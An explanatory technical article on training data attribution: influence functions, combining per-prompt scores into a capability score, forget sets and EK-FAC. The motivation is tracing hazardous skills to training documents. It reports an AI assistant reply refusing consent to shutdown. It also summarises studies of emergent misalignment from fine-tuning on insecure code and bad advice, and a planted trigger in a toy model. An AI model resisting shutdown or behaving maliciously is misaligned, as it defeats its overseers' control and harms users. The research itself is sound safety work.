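# Tracing a whole capability of a language model to its training documents by aggregating influence estimates

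## What it means to trace a capability to training documents

Training data attribution means estimating how much each training document contributed to something a model does. A language model learns from millions or billions of documents (web pages, books, papers, code), and the finished model contains no record of which documents led to which skills. This matters most when a skill is hazardous. If a model can give competent help with growing a dangerous virus, its developer would want to know which documents gave it that skill, and whether they could be listed and left out when training the next model.

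Developers want such lists to decide which training documents to filter out. Researchers on unlearning (further training meant to make a finished model behave as if it had never seen certain documents) want them to identify which documents to target. Auditors want to check a developer's account of where a dangerous skill came from, or its claim to have filtered out the source.

### The counterfactual and the cost of testing it

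Attribution rests on a counterfactual: how would the model differ if its developer had left a given document out of training? Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write this as a difference between two training runs, one on the full dataset and one on the dataset without the document. The same measurement on both models gives two numbers, and the gap between them is the document's influence. The usual measurement is the loss on a query. A query is a prompt with a completion, and the loss is low when the model assigns that completion a high probability. So, for a document $z$ and a query $q$,

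$$\text{influence}(z,q) = L(q)_{\text{trained without } z} - L(q)_{\text{trained with } z}.$$

With this sign, a positive value means that the document helps the model on the query. Some papers use the opposite sign.

Nobody can directly measure how removing each training document would change a large model, because that takes one full retraining per document. A corpus of a billion documents would need a billion pretraining runs. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) calls this infeasible for large language models, and *Concept Influence* (2026) describes leave-one-out retraining as prohibitively expensive even for small models. The initial weights and the order of the data also vary randomly between runs, so two runs on identical data can give different models, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues stress. The effect of one document in a billion would almost certainly be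 lost in that noise unless someone repeated every run many times.

### The influence function

An influence score is an estimate of the same difference from a model that already exists, without retraining. Most work on large language models gets it from the influence function, a tool of robust statistics. In place of outright deletion, imagine a dial that sets the document's weight in the training loss. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, go through the derivation. First find how fast the best parameters move as the dial turns away from its normal setting. Then extend that rate in a straight line to the point where the document's weight is zero. The chain rule converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the query's loss, and the result, up to a constant factor, is

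$$I(z,q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z).$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The document gradient, $\nabla L(z)$, has one number per parameter and gives the direction and strength of the document's push on the model in training. $H$ is the curvature, or Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and measures how sharply the loss over the whole corpus rises as the parameters move. The same push moves the parameters less in directions where the curvature is high, because moving them would raise the loss on the rest of the corpus more. Multiplying by the inverse, $H^{-1}$, accounts for this. The query gradient, $\nabla L(q)$, shows how the query's loss responds to each parameter. The score is positive if the document moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the query's loss.

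A two-parameter example shows why the inverse curvature between the two gradients matters. Let the curvature be 10 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, and let the query gradient be (1, 1). Document A has gradient (2, 0) and document B has gradient (0, 1). The dot product with the query gradient gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Including the inverse curvature lowers A's score to 0.2 and leaves B's at 1, so B now ranks above A.

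Grosse and colleagues point out that multiplying the query gradient by the inverse curvature first saves computation, because this demanding step is then done only once per query. Each document then requires one gradient and one dot product. For a model with a billion parameters, the curvature matrix has a billion rows and a billion columns, which is too large to work with directly. Large-scale work therefore relies on shortcuts such as EK-FAC, which approximates the curvature layer by layer, or projecting the gradients to a smaller size.

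### Damping, and the question the formula really answers

The derivation assumes that training ended at a single minimum, with the loss rising in every direction from it. Neural networks violate this assumption because they have so many parameters that the loss is flat in some directions, and a curvature of zero has no inverse. Developers also stop training before the minimum, so the loss may still curve downwards in some directions. The standard fix is to replace $H$ with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a similar matrix that has no negative curvature under the usual losses, and then apply damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. With $\lambda$ at 0.001, the multiplier for a direction of curvature 10 hardly changes, while a flat direction gets a multiplier of 1,000 instead of an infinite one.

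Damping is more than a numerical trick, since it is equivalent to a penalty on moving the parameters away from their trained values. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what the repaired formula approximates and named it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For the removal of a document $z$ from a model with trained parameters $\theta_s$, it is the solution of

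$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta,\theta_s) \; - \; \epsilon\, L(z,\theta) \; + \; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2 .$$

The first term, a sum of Bregman divergences, penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data. The middle term raises the loss on the document, as if to make the model forget it, and the last keeps the parameters close to their original values. The PBRF therefore describes a local response, namely how the finished model would change if we raised its loss on one document while disturbing everything else as little as possible. *Steering by Influence* (2026) restates this result by describing the repaired formula as the exact influence on a different object.

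Retraining from scratch is a different experiment, and the two can disagree completely. Bae and colleagues trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits, deleted twenty random examples, one at a time, and compared the predicted changes in test loss with the real ones. For a simple multilayer network, the rank correlation was 0.01 with retraining from the original starting weights, 0.35 with retraining from the finished model, and 0.99 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, a deeper network, the correlations were −0.06, 0.09 and 0.76. Agreement with the PBRF was only 0.52 for one older architecture, but the pattern held across all five networks. Most of the discrepancy came from the different starting point, the penalty from damping, and training having stopped early, so that any further training would have moved the model whatever data it used.

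How much this matters for capabilities is an open question. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits, and a broad skill may well depend on such events. If a document helped to build a general mechanism early on, a small change to the finished model will not undo that. However, Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer a newer justification for influence functions that doesn't assume a single minimum. They prove, under assumptions of their own, that once training has gone on long enough, influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation, a method that follows a document's effect through every step of training. So the formula has some connection to the real course of training, though a looser one than its textbook derivation suggests.

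### The linear datamodeling score

Deleting a single document makes a poor test because the effect is so small. The standard test, which *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced as the linear datamodeling score (LDS), removes large random parts of the data. It relies on nearly all attribution methods being additive, meaning that the predicted effect of a group of documents is the sum of their individual scores. The evaluator draws random subsets of the training data and uses these sums to predict how well a model trained on each subset will do on the query. The evaluator then trains the models and computes the rank correlation between the predictions and the outcomes, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for chance.

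Suppose a training set has four documents, A to D, with influence scores of 4, 3, 1 and 0 on some query. We consider four subsets of two documents each.

| Documents kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Query loss after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7 | 1 | 2.1 | 1 |
| A, C | 5 | 2 | 2.4 | 3 |
| B, C | 4 | 3 | 2.3 | 2 |
| C, D | 1 | 4 | 3.0 | 4 |

The middle two subsets are swapped, so the rank correlation is 0.8. The full LDS averages this correlation over many queries. Because only the order counts, a method could score 1 and still be badly wrong about how much the loss would rise.

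Computing the linear datamodeling score (LDS) takes a lot of compute because it requires training many models. Park and colleagues say it needs 100 to 500, and *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets and retrained on each with several random seeds. According to *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026), this limits the evaluation to small scales, so no LDS exists for a model close to frontier scale. Random variation between training runs also lowers the score. In the paper's image task, the variance from retraining noise was 3.43 times the variance from the choice of data. By its formula, even perfect predictions would score below 0.8 on that task with five seeds per subset. In its two language tasks the ratio was 0.39 or less, which raises the maximum score to about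 0.96 or higher with the same number of seeds. An LDS of 0.4 can therefore reflect different prediction quality in different tasks.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports the best published scores. It computes the influence function exactly, by differentiating through the whole training run, and tests the predictions by dropping random 1% portions of the data. It scored 0.96 on an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods, and 0.97 on a two-billion-parameter language model during instruction tuning, where existing methods did no better than guessing. It also fixes the starting weights and the data order, which removes the noise and changes the question to what would have happened to this particular model. The results suggest that straight-line extrapolation is sound for small random removals, and that much of the error in methods that use less compute comes from how they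 approximate the derivative. The approach is hard to apply to capabilities, which need many queries. Sindlinger and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison because they scale poorly to many queries.

Additive scores also can't represent interactions between documents. Suppose a model learns a skill only if it trains on at least one document from each of two pairs, and the documents within each pair are interchangeable. All four documents deserve the same score, so every subset of two has the same predicted value, but only four of the six possible subsets teach the skill. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports a milder case from real retraining. On a task with twelve groups of training data, a predictor that allowed for interactions between groups reached a rank correlation of 0.164, while additive scores got an LDS of 0.031, both of which are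 low.

### From one output to a capability

Influence functions were first used on language models to explain single outputs, by estimating which training documents made a particular text more probable. In a well-known example, Grosse and colleagues studied a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. The most influential passage they found for their 52-billion-parameter model was a scene from a novel in which the ship's computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay.

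A capability is too broad to measure by the loss on any single completion. A model that can plan a chemical synthesis can do it for many compounds, in many phrasings, including ones that no tester has thought of. The usual approach is to assemble a query set, often an existing benchmark, and combine each document's influence scores across the set into a capability score, usually by some kind of mean.

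The benchmark is only a stand-in for the capability, and a better formula would not change that. It covers a small part of the capability and also tests other skills. A multiple-choice virology exam, for example, partly tests reading comprehension and familiarity with multiple-choice exams, so documents that teach those will get positive scores. A hazard depends on what the model can get right, but the formula needs a differentiable quantity, usually the loss on a reference answer. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of quantity matters on a simple clothing-image classifier for which they could compute influence exactly. Replacing the query loss with the raw output for the correct class, or with a hard margin over the competing classes, produced significantly different rankings of the training examples. The rankings differed because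 they measured influence on different quantities, not because of approximation error.

A capability may also have no definite set of source documents. Sindlinger and colleagues needed properties that they could remove cleanly from a corpus, so they chose facts and narrow points of grammar, which plausibly depend on specific examples. They concede that a model may instead acquire a property by combining other things it has learned, in which case no filtered set of documents fully isolates it. This is fairly unlikely for a fact such as the capital of Poland, but much more likely for a capability such as troubleshooting a failed experiment.

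### Forget sets

A forget set is the set of documents to leave out of training, or to unlearn, in order to remove a capability. What matters is the joint effect of removing these documents, so simply taking the top of a corpus ranked by capability score can fail, because the ranking scores each document separately. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the leave-one-out counterfactual is prone to missing effects of groups. For example, if forty web pages carry the same laboratory protocol, leaving out any one of them changes almost nothing. Adding up these individual effects therefore predicts almost no change from leaving out all forty, even though that might be the only removal that works. A forget set must also preserve the model's other capabilities, and a general chemistry textbook could rank high on a hazardous query set while supporting a lot of harmless work.

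The PBRF extends easily to a group of examples, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) does this by summing their losses in the middle term. It is less certain that the estimates stay accurate for groups. When Bae and colleagues removed a growing share of a small network's training examples, the error of the straight-line approximation rose sharply, and the gap between retraining from scratch and retraining from the finished model also widened. A few thousand pages out of a billion are a tiny share of the training examples, but they could be most of the corpus's material on a hazardous subject.

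## How scores for single prompts are combined into a score for a capability

Suppose an evaluator uses 2,000 exam questions to represent competence in virology. The influence function gives every training document 2,000 scores, one per question, but ranking the corpus requires a single number per document. Vaguer capabilities need the same step, including social reasoning, to which *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) applies attribution. The usual choice is the mean, partly because simple calculus makes it possible to compute with very little compute. Other rules can reorder the ranking completely, and some suit particular purposes better.

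### One averaged query in place of thousands

Write $q_1, \dots, q_m$ for the queries. The gradient of their mean loss is the mean of their gradients, $\bar g$, and the rest of the influence formula, $H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$, is the same for every query. The mean of a document's scores is therefore

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} I(z,q_j) \;=\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla L(q_j)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z) \;=\; \bar g^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z), \qquad \bar g=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla L(q_j).$$

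The average of the $m$ separate scores on the left exactly equals the single score on the right, which is the document's influence on the mean loss. This remains true with damping, EK-FAC or any other substitute for the curvature, provided that every query gets the same substitute.

In the earlier two-parameter example, the curvature was 10 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, and document A had gradient (2, 0). Document A scores 0.2 on a query with gradient (1, 1) and 0.6 on a query with gradient (3, −1), so its mean score is 0.4. Scoring it against the mean query gradient, (2, 0), gives the same result, 2 × 2 / 10 = 0.4.

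Averaging the query gradients saves a lot of memory and computation on the query side. For a model with a billion parameters, one gradient takes about 4 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so 2,000 of them take 8 terabytes. A running average needs at most two gradients in memory at a time. The evaluator then multiplies by the inverse curvature once instead of 2,000 times, and computes one dot product per document. *Concept Influence* averages the gradients of its chosen queries one at a time for this reason. Averaging does not reduce the computation needed to get a gradient for every training document, which is the larger share on a big corpus.

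Weighted means have the same property, so an evaluator can decide how much each part of the query set should count. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attribute a language model's grasp of fifteen points of grammar to its training documents. Several of these points have more than one type of test sentence. For those, the researchers average scores within each type first and then across types, so a type with many surviving examples does not outweigh a type with few.

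The shortcut does not give a document's scores on individual questions. A document with a mean score of 2 might help a little on every question or a great deal on one. An evaluator can recover the separate scores for the top few thousand documents with a modest amount of computation, but this will miss documents that rank low because their large positive and negative scores cancelled out.

### Normalised gradients and the maximum in LESS

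Query gradients differ greatly in length. The loss gradient is tiny for a question that the model answers correctly with near certainty, but may be large for one that it gets badly wrong. Large gradients dominate the mean, so some methods divide each query gradient by its length before averaging.

Normalising each query's gradient to unit length before averaging can reverse a ranking. For example, if two queries have gradients (10, 0) and (0, 1) and curvature is ignored, a document with gradient (1, 0) has a mean score of 5 and a document with gradient (0, 4) has a mean score of 2. After normalisation, the scores are 0.5 and 2. The computing shortcut still works because the normalised gradients can be averaged into one combined query. However, the score now measures the document's influence on a weighted loss instead of the mean loss, with each query weighted by one divided by the length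 of its gradient. *Uncovering Intrinsic Capabilities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule of this kind for models that handle both images and text. It averages the cosines between the update from a training example and the update from each query.

Normalising the training documents' gradients is a separate choice, made for a different reason. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) wanted to pick the best 5% of about 270,000 instruction-tuning examples for teaching a model a particular skill. Their loss averages over the tokens of an example's completion, and they found that longer completions had smaller gradients. Plain dot products therefore ranked short examples far too high, and models trained on the selection did markedly worse. Cosine similarity removes the effect of gradient size. Dividing by the size of a document's gradient keeps the score linear in the query gradient,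 because the divisor is the same for every query.

LESS gives up the single combined query at a later step. For each subtask $j$ of a benchmark it averages the query gradients into $\bar g_j$, compares this average with the update $\Gamma(z)$ that the Adam optimiser would make on training example $z$, and keeps only the best result:

$$\text{score}(z)=\max_j \sum_i \bar\eta_i \cos\!\big(\bar g_j(\theta_i),\, \Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big).$$

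The sum runs over copies of the model saved after each epoch of a short training run, weighted by the learning rate $\bar\eta_i$, and the formula has no curvature term. Because the formula takes a maximum, no single query gradient can reproduce the scores for all documents. MMLU, a general knowledge exam, has 57 subjects, so each training example needs 57 comparisons, rather than one for each of the 285 questions in the query set.

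The maximum makes sense for choosing data to add, because an example about contract law may be worth including even if it does nothing for physics. Xia and colleagues report that training on the selected 5% often beat training on all the data. The maximum is riskier for explaining a capability, because it ignores any harm a document does on the other subtasks. It also picks up noise. LESS had between one and five examples per subtask, and if a document had no real effect on any of 57 subjects, the largest of 57 independent noisy estimates would still average about 2.3 standard errors above zero.

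*Uncovering Intrinsic Capabilities* raises a related objection to assigning each training example only to the capability on which it scores highest. Many examples help with several capabilities, so the paper counts an example towards every capability on which its score is close to its highest. It also groups subtasks whose average gradient-based updates point in similar directions, instead of relying on the benchmark's own divisions. Grouped this way, a benchmark with 32 broad kinds of task fell into three groups. The subject headings of an exam may likewise be a poor guide to which questions draw on the same training data.

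### Smooth stand-ins for accuracy

Evaluators normally report a capability as accuracy, which has no useful gradient. Each answer is either right or wrong, so a tiny change in the parameters nearly always leaves accuracy unchanged and very occasionally makes it jump. Dai and colleagues point out that the gradient is zero in the first case and doesn't exist in the second.

The default substitute is the loss on the right answer, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives it. An alternative is the log-odds, which compare the right answer with everything else the model might have produced. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, give the relation between the two for a single token:

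$$L_{\text{odds}} = -\log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{odds}}.$$

Both gradients point in the same direction, so for one query with a one-token answer, switching the objective multiplies every document's score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. The choice matters when queries are averaged, because the ordinary loss weights each query by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the right answer. This weight is 0.95 when $p$ is 0.05 and 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. The ordinary loss therefore gives more weight to questions the model finds hard, and using the log-odds avoids down-weighting the ones it has mastered.

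Where each prompt comes with a right and a wrong answer, the natural quantity is the margin between them. Dai and colleagues use pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as a sentence with "themselves" where grammar requires it and the same sentence with "herself". If $s(x)$ is the log-probability that the model gives to a sentence, then the margin and the loss they build from it are

$$m = s(x^{+}) - s(x^{-}), \qquad L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad \nabla L_{\text{margin}} = -\sigma(-m)\,\nabla m,$$

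where $x^{+}$ is the right answer, $x^{-}$ the wrong one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A positive margin means that the model prefers the right answer. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is close to 0 for pairs that the model gets right with confidence, one half for a pair on which it is undecided, and close to 1 for a pair that it gets badly wrong.

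The last property can be a drawback, because a pair on which the model is badly wrong gets almost full weight even though no small change to the model would alter the answer. An evaluator who wants to stay close to accuracy can use $\sigma(m)$ itself, a smoothed version of the right-or-wrong score that gives the most weight to pairs near the boundary. The table compares the weight that each objective puts on the gradient of the margin, depending on how the model divides its probability between the two answers.

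| Share of probability on the right answer | Margin $m$ | Logistic margin loss | Smoothed accuracy $\sigma(m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

All three columns have an advantage over the plain loss, which is that the effect of features the two answers share, such as vocabulary or layout, tends to cancel. A document that makes both answers more probable by the same factor leaves the margin unchanged. But the result depends heavily on the choice of wrong answer. If a question about a laboratory protocol offers an absurd alternative, documents that teach ordinary common sense will score well. An alternative that only a specialist would reject comes closer to isolating the expertise, but a specialist has to write it. Choosing between two answers is also easier than producing the right one unprompted, and a capability is usually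 hazardous because the model can produce the answer.

### Three rules applied to four documents

The following invented scores measure the influence of four documents, A to D, on four prompts that test a hazardous skill. The evaluator also has a control task that tests something harmless. Only B has any influence on the control task, with a mean score of 3.

| Document | Scores on the four prompts | Mean | Maximum | Mean minus control |
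|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 4, 5, −4, −5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 2, 2.5, 2, 2 | 2.125 | 2.5 | 2.125 |

The mean ranks the documents B, D, A, C. It favours documents that help a little on every prompt. B helps a little across the harmless task too, so it could easily be a guide to sitting exams or a general textbook.

Using the maximum changes the order to A, C, B, D. Document A might be a web page that contains the answer to the first prompt. Finding such pages is worthwhile if the hazard is a single fact, but A doesn't help with the rest of the skill. Document C comes second although it hurts the model on two prompts as much as it helps on the other two. A page that teaches an outdated method could have this effect if the method is right for some questions and wrong for others.

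Subtracting the control ranks D first and A second, with B and C tied at zero. Most people who ask where a hazardous skill came from have in mind a document like D, which helps on every prompt and has no influence on the harmless task. This contrast rule takes as little compute as the mean, since the evaluator can subtract the mean gradient of the control queries from the mean gradient of the target queries and use the difference as one query.

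The evaluator has to judge how much of the control score to subtract. In the example, D overtakes B once the evaluator subtracts about 30% of it. The control queries may also have much larger gradients than the target queries, in which case subtracting the full score gives the control far more weight than it appears to. A more serious problem is that a low contrast score doesn't mean the skill could survive without the document. If the model learned chemistry mainly from B, and the hazardous skill needs chemistry, then the skill depends heavily on B. The rule ranks B last because removing it would also do harm elsewhere. That justifies leaving B out of a forget set, but not ranking it last in an explanation of how the model acquired the skill.

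### What the prompts must be like

Any query set is a sample from the larger collection of prompts that could test the capability, so every capability score has a sampling error. Its standard error is roughly $s/\sqrt{m}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the document's scores over the $m$ prompts. D's score is 2.125 with a standard error of 0.125. A's score is 2 with a standard error of 2, so a different set of four prompts could easily put A well above D or give it a score of zero. Reducing A's standard error to 0.2 would take 400 prompts. The error matters most at the top of a ranking of millions of documents, because some documents will rank there because they happened to suit the sampled prompts. One quick check is to split the query set randomly into halves, average the scores in each half, and see whether both halves produce the same top documents.

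Fairly few prompts seem to be enough for narrow targets. Dai and colleagues used 307 to 462 sentence pairs as queries for each point of grammar and kept many more for evaluation. They reason that evaluation needs more pairs because the changes it has to detect in the model may be small, while the query set only has to estimate one mean gradient. *Concept Influence* found little difference between using the most informative query and using the top five. A broad skill needs more prompts, since they have less in common and $s$ is larger.

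Averaging over more prompts does not remove the effect of features that all the prompts share. For a multiple-choice virology exam, averaging cancels much of what is specific to each question, but the combined score still reflects skill at taking such exams as well as knowledge of virology. Yu and colleagues showed that a shared format can make attribution much less accurate. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented functions, such as one that always returns the same value, and then traced its answers back to the documents that defined each function. In one version, they added an equal number of documents that copied the format of the test queries but described irrelevant functions. The attribution method TRAK then recovered almost none of the right documents, and EK-FAC also became less accurate.

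Evaluators can reduce the problem by asking the same questions as multiple choice, open questions and passages to complete, so that format averages out along with the other differences. They can also subtract the score for a control task written in the same format as the target, or use the margin between two answers with identical layout. For a virology exam, the most informative control is probably a harmless biology exam, because a control on an unrelated subject removes the effect of exam technique but leaves that of general biology vocabulary.

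Mixing questions that the model gets right with questions that it gets wrong causes a different problem. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 on 80 questions and 0.05 on the other 20, and the log-odds gradients are all equally long. The ordinary loss weights each gradient by one minus the probability of the right answer, so the 80 successes have a total weight of 80 × 0.05 = 4, while the 20 failures have 20 × 0.95 = 19. More than four fifths of the weight in the mean query gradient then comes from questions that the model gets wrong. High-scoring documents would mostly be ones that push the model towards knowledge it still lacks, and the evaluator would present them as the source of a capability.

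It therefore makes sense to score the two groups separately and to explain an existing capability using the questions answered correctly. *Concept Influence* does something similar for behaviour by sampling replies from the fine-tuned model and using those that display the trait most strongly. On multiple-choice exams, some correct answers are lucky guesses. If a model scores 70% on questions with four options and picks at random whenever it lacks the knowledge to answer, it answered about 60% of the questions from knowledge and another 10% correctly by luck. Asking each question several times with the options in a different order would expose many of the guesses.

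Finally, some prompts have to stay out of the query set. An influence score predicts how a document affects the loss on the queries used to compute the score, so finding that removing the document raises the loss on those same queries partly just checks the calculation. Dai and colleagues used one set of sentence pairs to select documents and another to measure the effect of removing them. They divided the pairs at random within each type of test sentence, so both sets contain the same types, and the test covers new examples of familiar patterns. A stricter test for a hazardous capability would hold out whole formats or subtopics, because the capability matters most on requests that no evaluator has written.

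### Replacing the loss with an internal direction

A long query set tries to capture a concept by piling up examples of it. *Concept Influence* (the work of researchers at FAR.AI, EleutherAI and the University of Toronto) takes the concept from inside the model instead. Earlier work found that some traits correspond to directions in a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. A researcher can find such a direction $v$ with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, or with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into a large number of more interpretable features. The strength of the concept in a text $x$ is the dot product of $v$ with the activation $a(x)$ at some layer, and this takes the place of the query loss:

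$$I_v(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta \big(v^{\top}a(x)\big)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

The minus sign makes the score positive for documents that strengthen the concept, since a higher activation means more of the concept, while a higher loss means less skill. The method still needs some text $x$ on which to measure the activation, but incidental features of the text have less effect because only the part of the gradient that affects the chosen direction counts.

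The paper illustrates the difference with a reply that advised violent revenge and happened to mention identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions rated topics including legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences as the most influential. When the target was a direction for "evil", the most influential topics were criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

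The main tests of Concept Influence concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. The researchers used four datasets, containing extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistaken arithmetic, and made half of each dataset harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each mixture, scored every example, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, and fine-tuned again. A language model then rated how evil the retrained model was on a scale from 0 to 100. On all four datasets, removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced this trait more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. Training only on an influential subset of the insecure-code mixture strengthened the trait, giving a score of about 10, compared with about 1 for the full mixture.

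Much faster versions of Concept Influence did nearly as well in some cases. One approximation ignores the curvature and the way activations depend on the parameters. It compares the activation on the training example with the activation on the model's own reply to the same prompt, along the direction $v$. Leaving out the model's reply as well gives a "vector filter", $v^{\top}a(z)$, which measures how strongly the example displays the concept. For 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds and ordinary influence functions 1,161, not counting the time to prepare the inverse curvature. The comparison with the model's own reply took 142 seconds and the vector filter 57. The faster methods became unreliable when the training examples didn't resemble the behaviour. On the arithmetic mistakes, which display nothing recognisably evil, the vector filter sometimes failed completely.

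The advantage of Concept Influence was also smaller on ordinary data. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, which raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. They then trained on only the examples with the lowest evil scores. When they kept very little of the data, Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions, though the difference was within the margin of error. It did better when they kept more than 10%. The vector filter did best: with 5% of the data, the model matched the instruction-following score from the full dataset and had an evil score of 0.8.

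Success may depend on how clearly the behaviour stands out in the data. An Alignment Forum post, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, examines broad behaviours that the openly released model OLMo displays after supervised fine-tuning, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. On most of these behaviours, probes, activation-based methods, EK-FAC and ratings by language models all worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", yet filtering out 10% of the data did not stop the model from using the phrase. In the emergent misalignment datasets, by contrast, half of the examples were bad by design, and the model had few other sources for the trait.

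The strength of a direction is a better target for traits than for capabilities. For a trait such as evil, it measures how much of the trait the model has. But a direction for virology is likely to respond to any text about viruses, including confident nonsense, so attributing its strength would find documents that make the model talk about virology, whether or not it is correct. A direction that separates correct from incorrect virology would solve this, if one exists, but the tests in *Concept Influence* don't show whether one does, because they cover only evil, sycophancy and, in a toy model, a planted trigger. For capabilities, a margin between right and wrong answers is the safer target for now.

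### Adding up the documents

For the effect of a whole set $S$, the usual step is to add up the scores of its documents, as evaluators do when they compute the LDS:

$$I(S,Q)=\sum_{z\in S} I(z,Q).$$

Adding influence scores over documents has a much weaker basis than averaging them over queries. The average over queries is exact because the gradient of a mean is the mean of the gradients. The sum over documents treats removing many documents together as if each were removed separately, so it fails when, for example, forty pages contain the same laboratory protocol.

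*Groups Don't Move as One* points out that the sum ignores how removing documents changes the curvature. Each document pushes the parameters in some direction and also contributes to the curvature, which resists movement. Removing a set of documents removes its share of that resistance, but the sum still uses the curvature of the full corpus. If every loss were exactly quadratic and the removed documents supplied half of the curvature in some direction, the parameters would move twice as far in that direction as the sum predicts. If the documents supplied 90% of the curvature, the parameters would move ten times as far.

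The paper measured the error on three small models by removing random groups of training examples and comparing predictions with the PBRF, the local response that influence functions approximate. The plain sum ranked the groups accurately but predicted the size of their effects less reliably. For a dog-versus-fish classifier with 30% of the examples removed, rescaling the sum by a single factor gave an $R^2$ (the share of the variation in the true effects that the predictions account for) of 0.891. Splitting each group into two clusters, each with its own factor, raised this to 0.945. Errors also tended to be larger when a group's members had widely different scores on the query, as they would in a group containing several documents like C.

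Random groups are an easy test because the rest of the corpus contains more of the same material. If the top documents in a capability ranking hold most of the corpus's material on a subject, they could supply most of the curvature in the directions that encode the skill. The sum of their influence estimates would then greatly underestimate the effect of removing them.

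## How influence is approximated in models with billions of parameters

To score documents, an evaluator has to multiply the query gradient by the inverse of the curvature matrix. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this matrix has 7 billion rows and columns, or about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries. At two bytes per entry, it would fill nearly 100 million one-terabyte disks, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

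Older methods use iterative solvers such as LiSSA and conjugate gradient, which improve a rough answer step by step without writing out the full curvature matrix. Each step multiplies that matrix by a vector, which takes at least as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues note that LiSSA often needs thousands of steps and has to start again for every query.

Averaging a query set into one gradient reduces this burden, because the solver then runs only once per capability. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, timed the alternatives on a very small language model. Conjugate gradient took 914 seconds per query. EK-FAC took 1.17 hours to set up and then less than 4 seconds per query, so it is faster overall from the fifth query onwards. An evaluator who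 also runs control tasks, splits the query set in half and scores some questions separately will soon need more than five queries.

### EK-FAC step by step

EK-FAC, or eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix, the never-negative substitute for the curvature. In a language model, this matrix is the average of each gradient's outer product with itself. The gradients come from tokens sampled from the model's predictions, not from the tokens that follow in the training text.

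The method first sets the curvature between parameters in different layers to zero, which leaves one block of the curvature matrix for each weight matrix.

It then factors each block into an input part and an output-gradient part. Let $a$ be the input to a linear layer for one token, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the layer's weights contains every entry of $a$ multiplied by every entry of $g$, written $a \otimes g$. The block is therefore the average of $aa^{\top} \otimes gg^{\top}$, and the approximation replaces this average of products with a product of averages:

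$$G_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[aa^{\top} \otimes gg^{\top}\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\big[aa^{\top}\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[gg^{\top}\big] = A \otimes S.$$

This would be exact if the inputs and the output gradients were independent of each other.

The next step is to diagonalise $A$ and $S$, which means finding the perpendicular axes along which each has no cross terms. Let $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ hold these axes. Every pairing of an axis of $A$ with an axis of $S$ gives one axis for the whole layer, and the approximate curvature along it is the product of the two eigenvalues. An older method, K-FAC, stops there. EK-FAC keeps the axes but discards the products, and measures the mean squared gradient along each axis directly:

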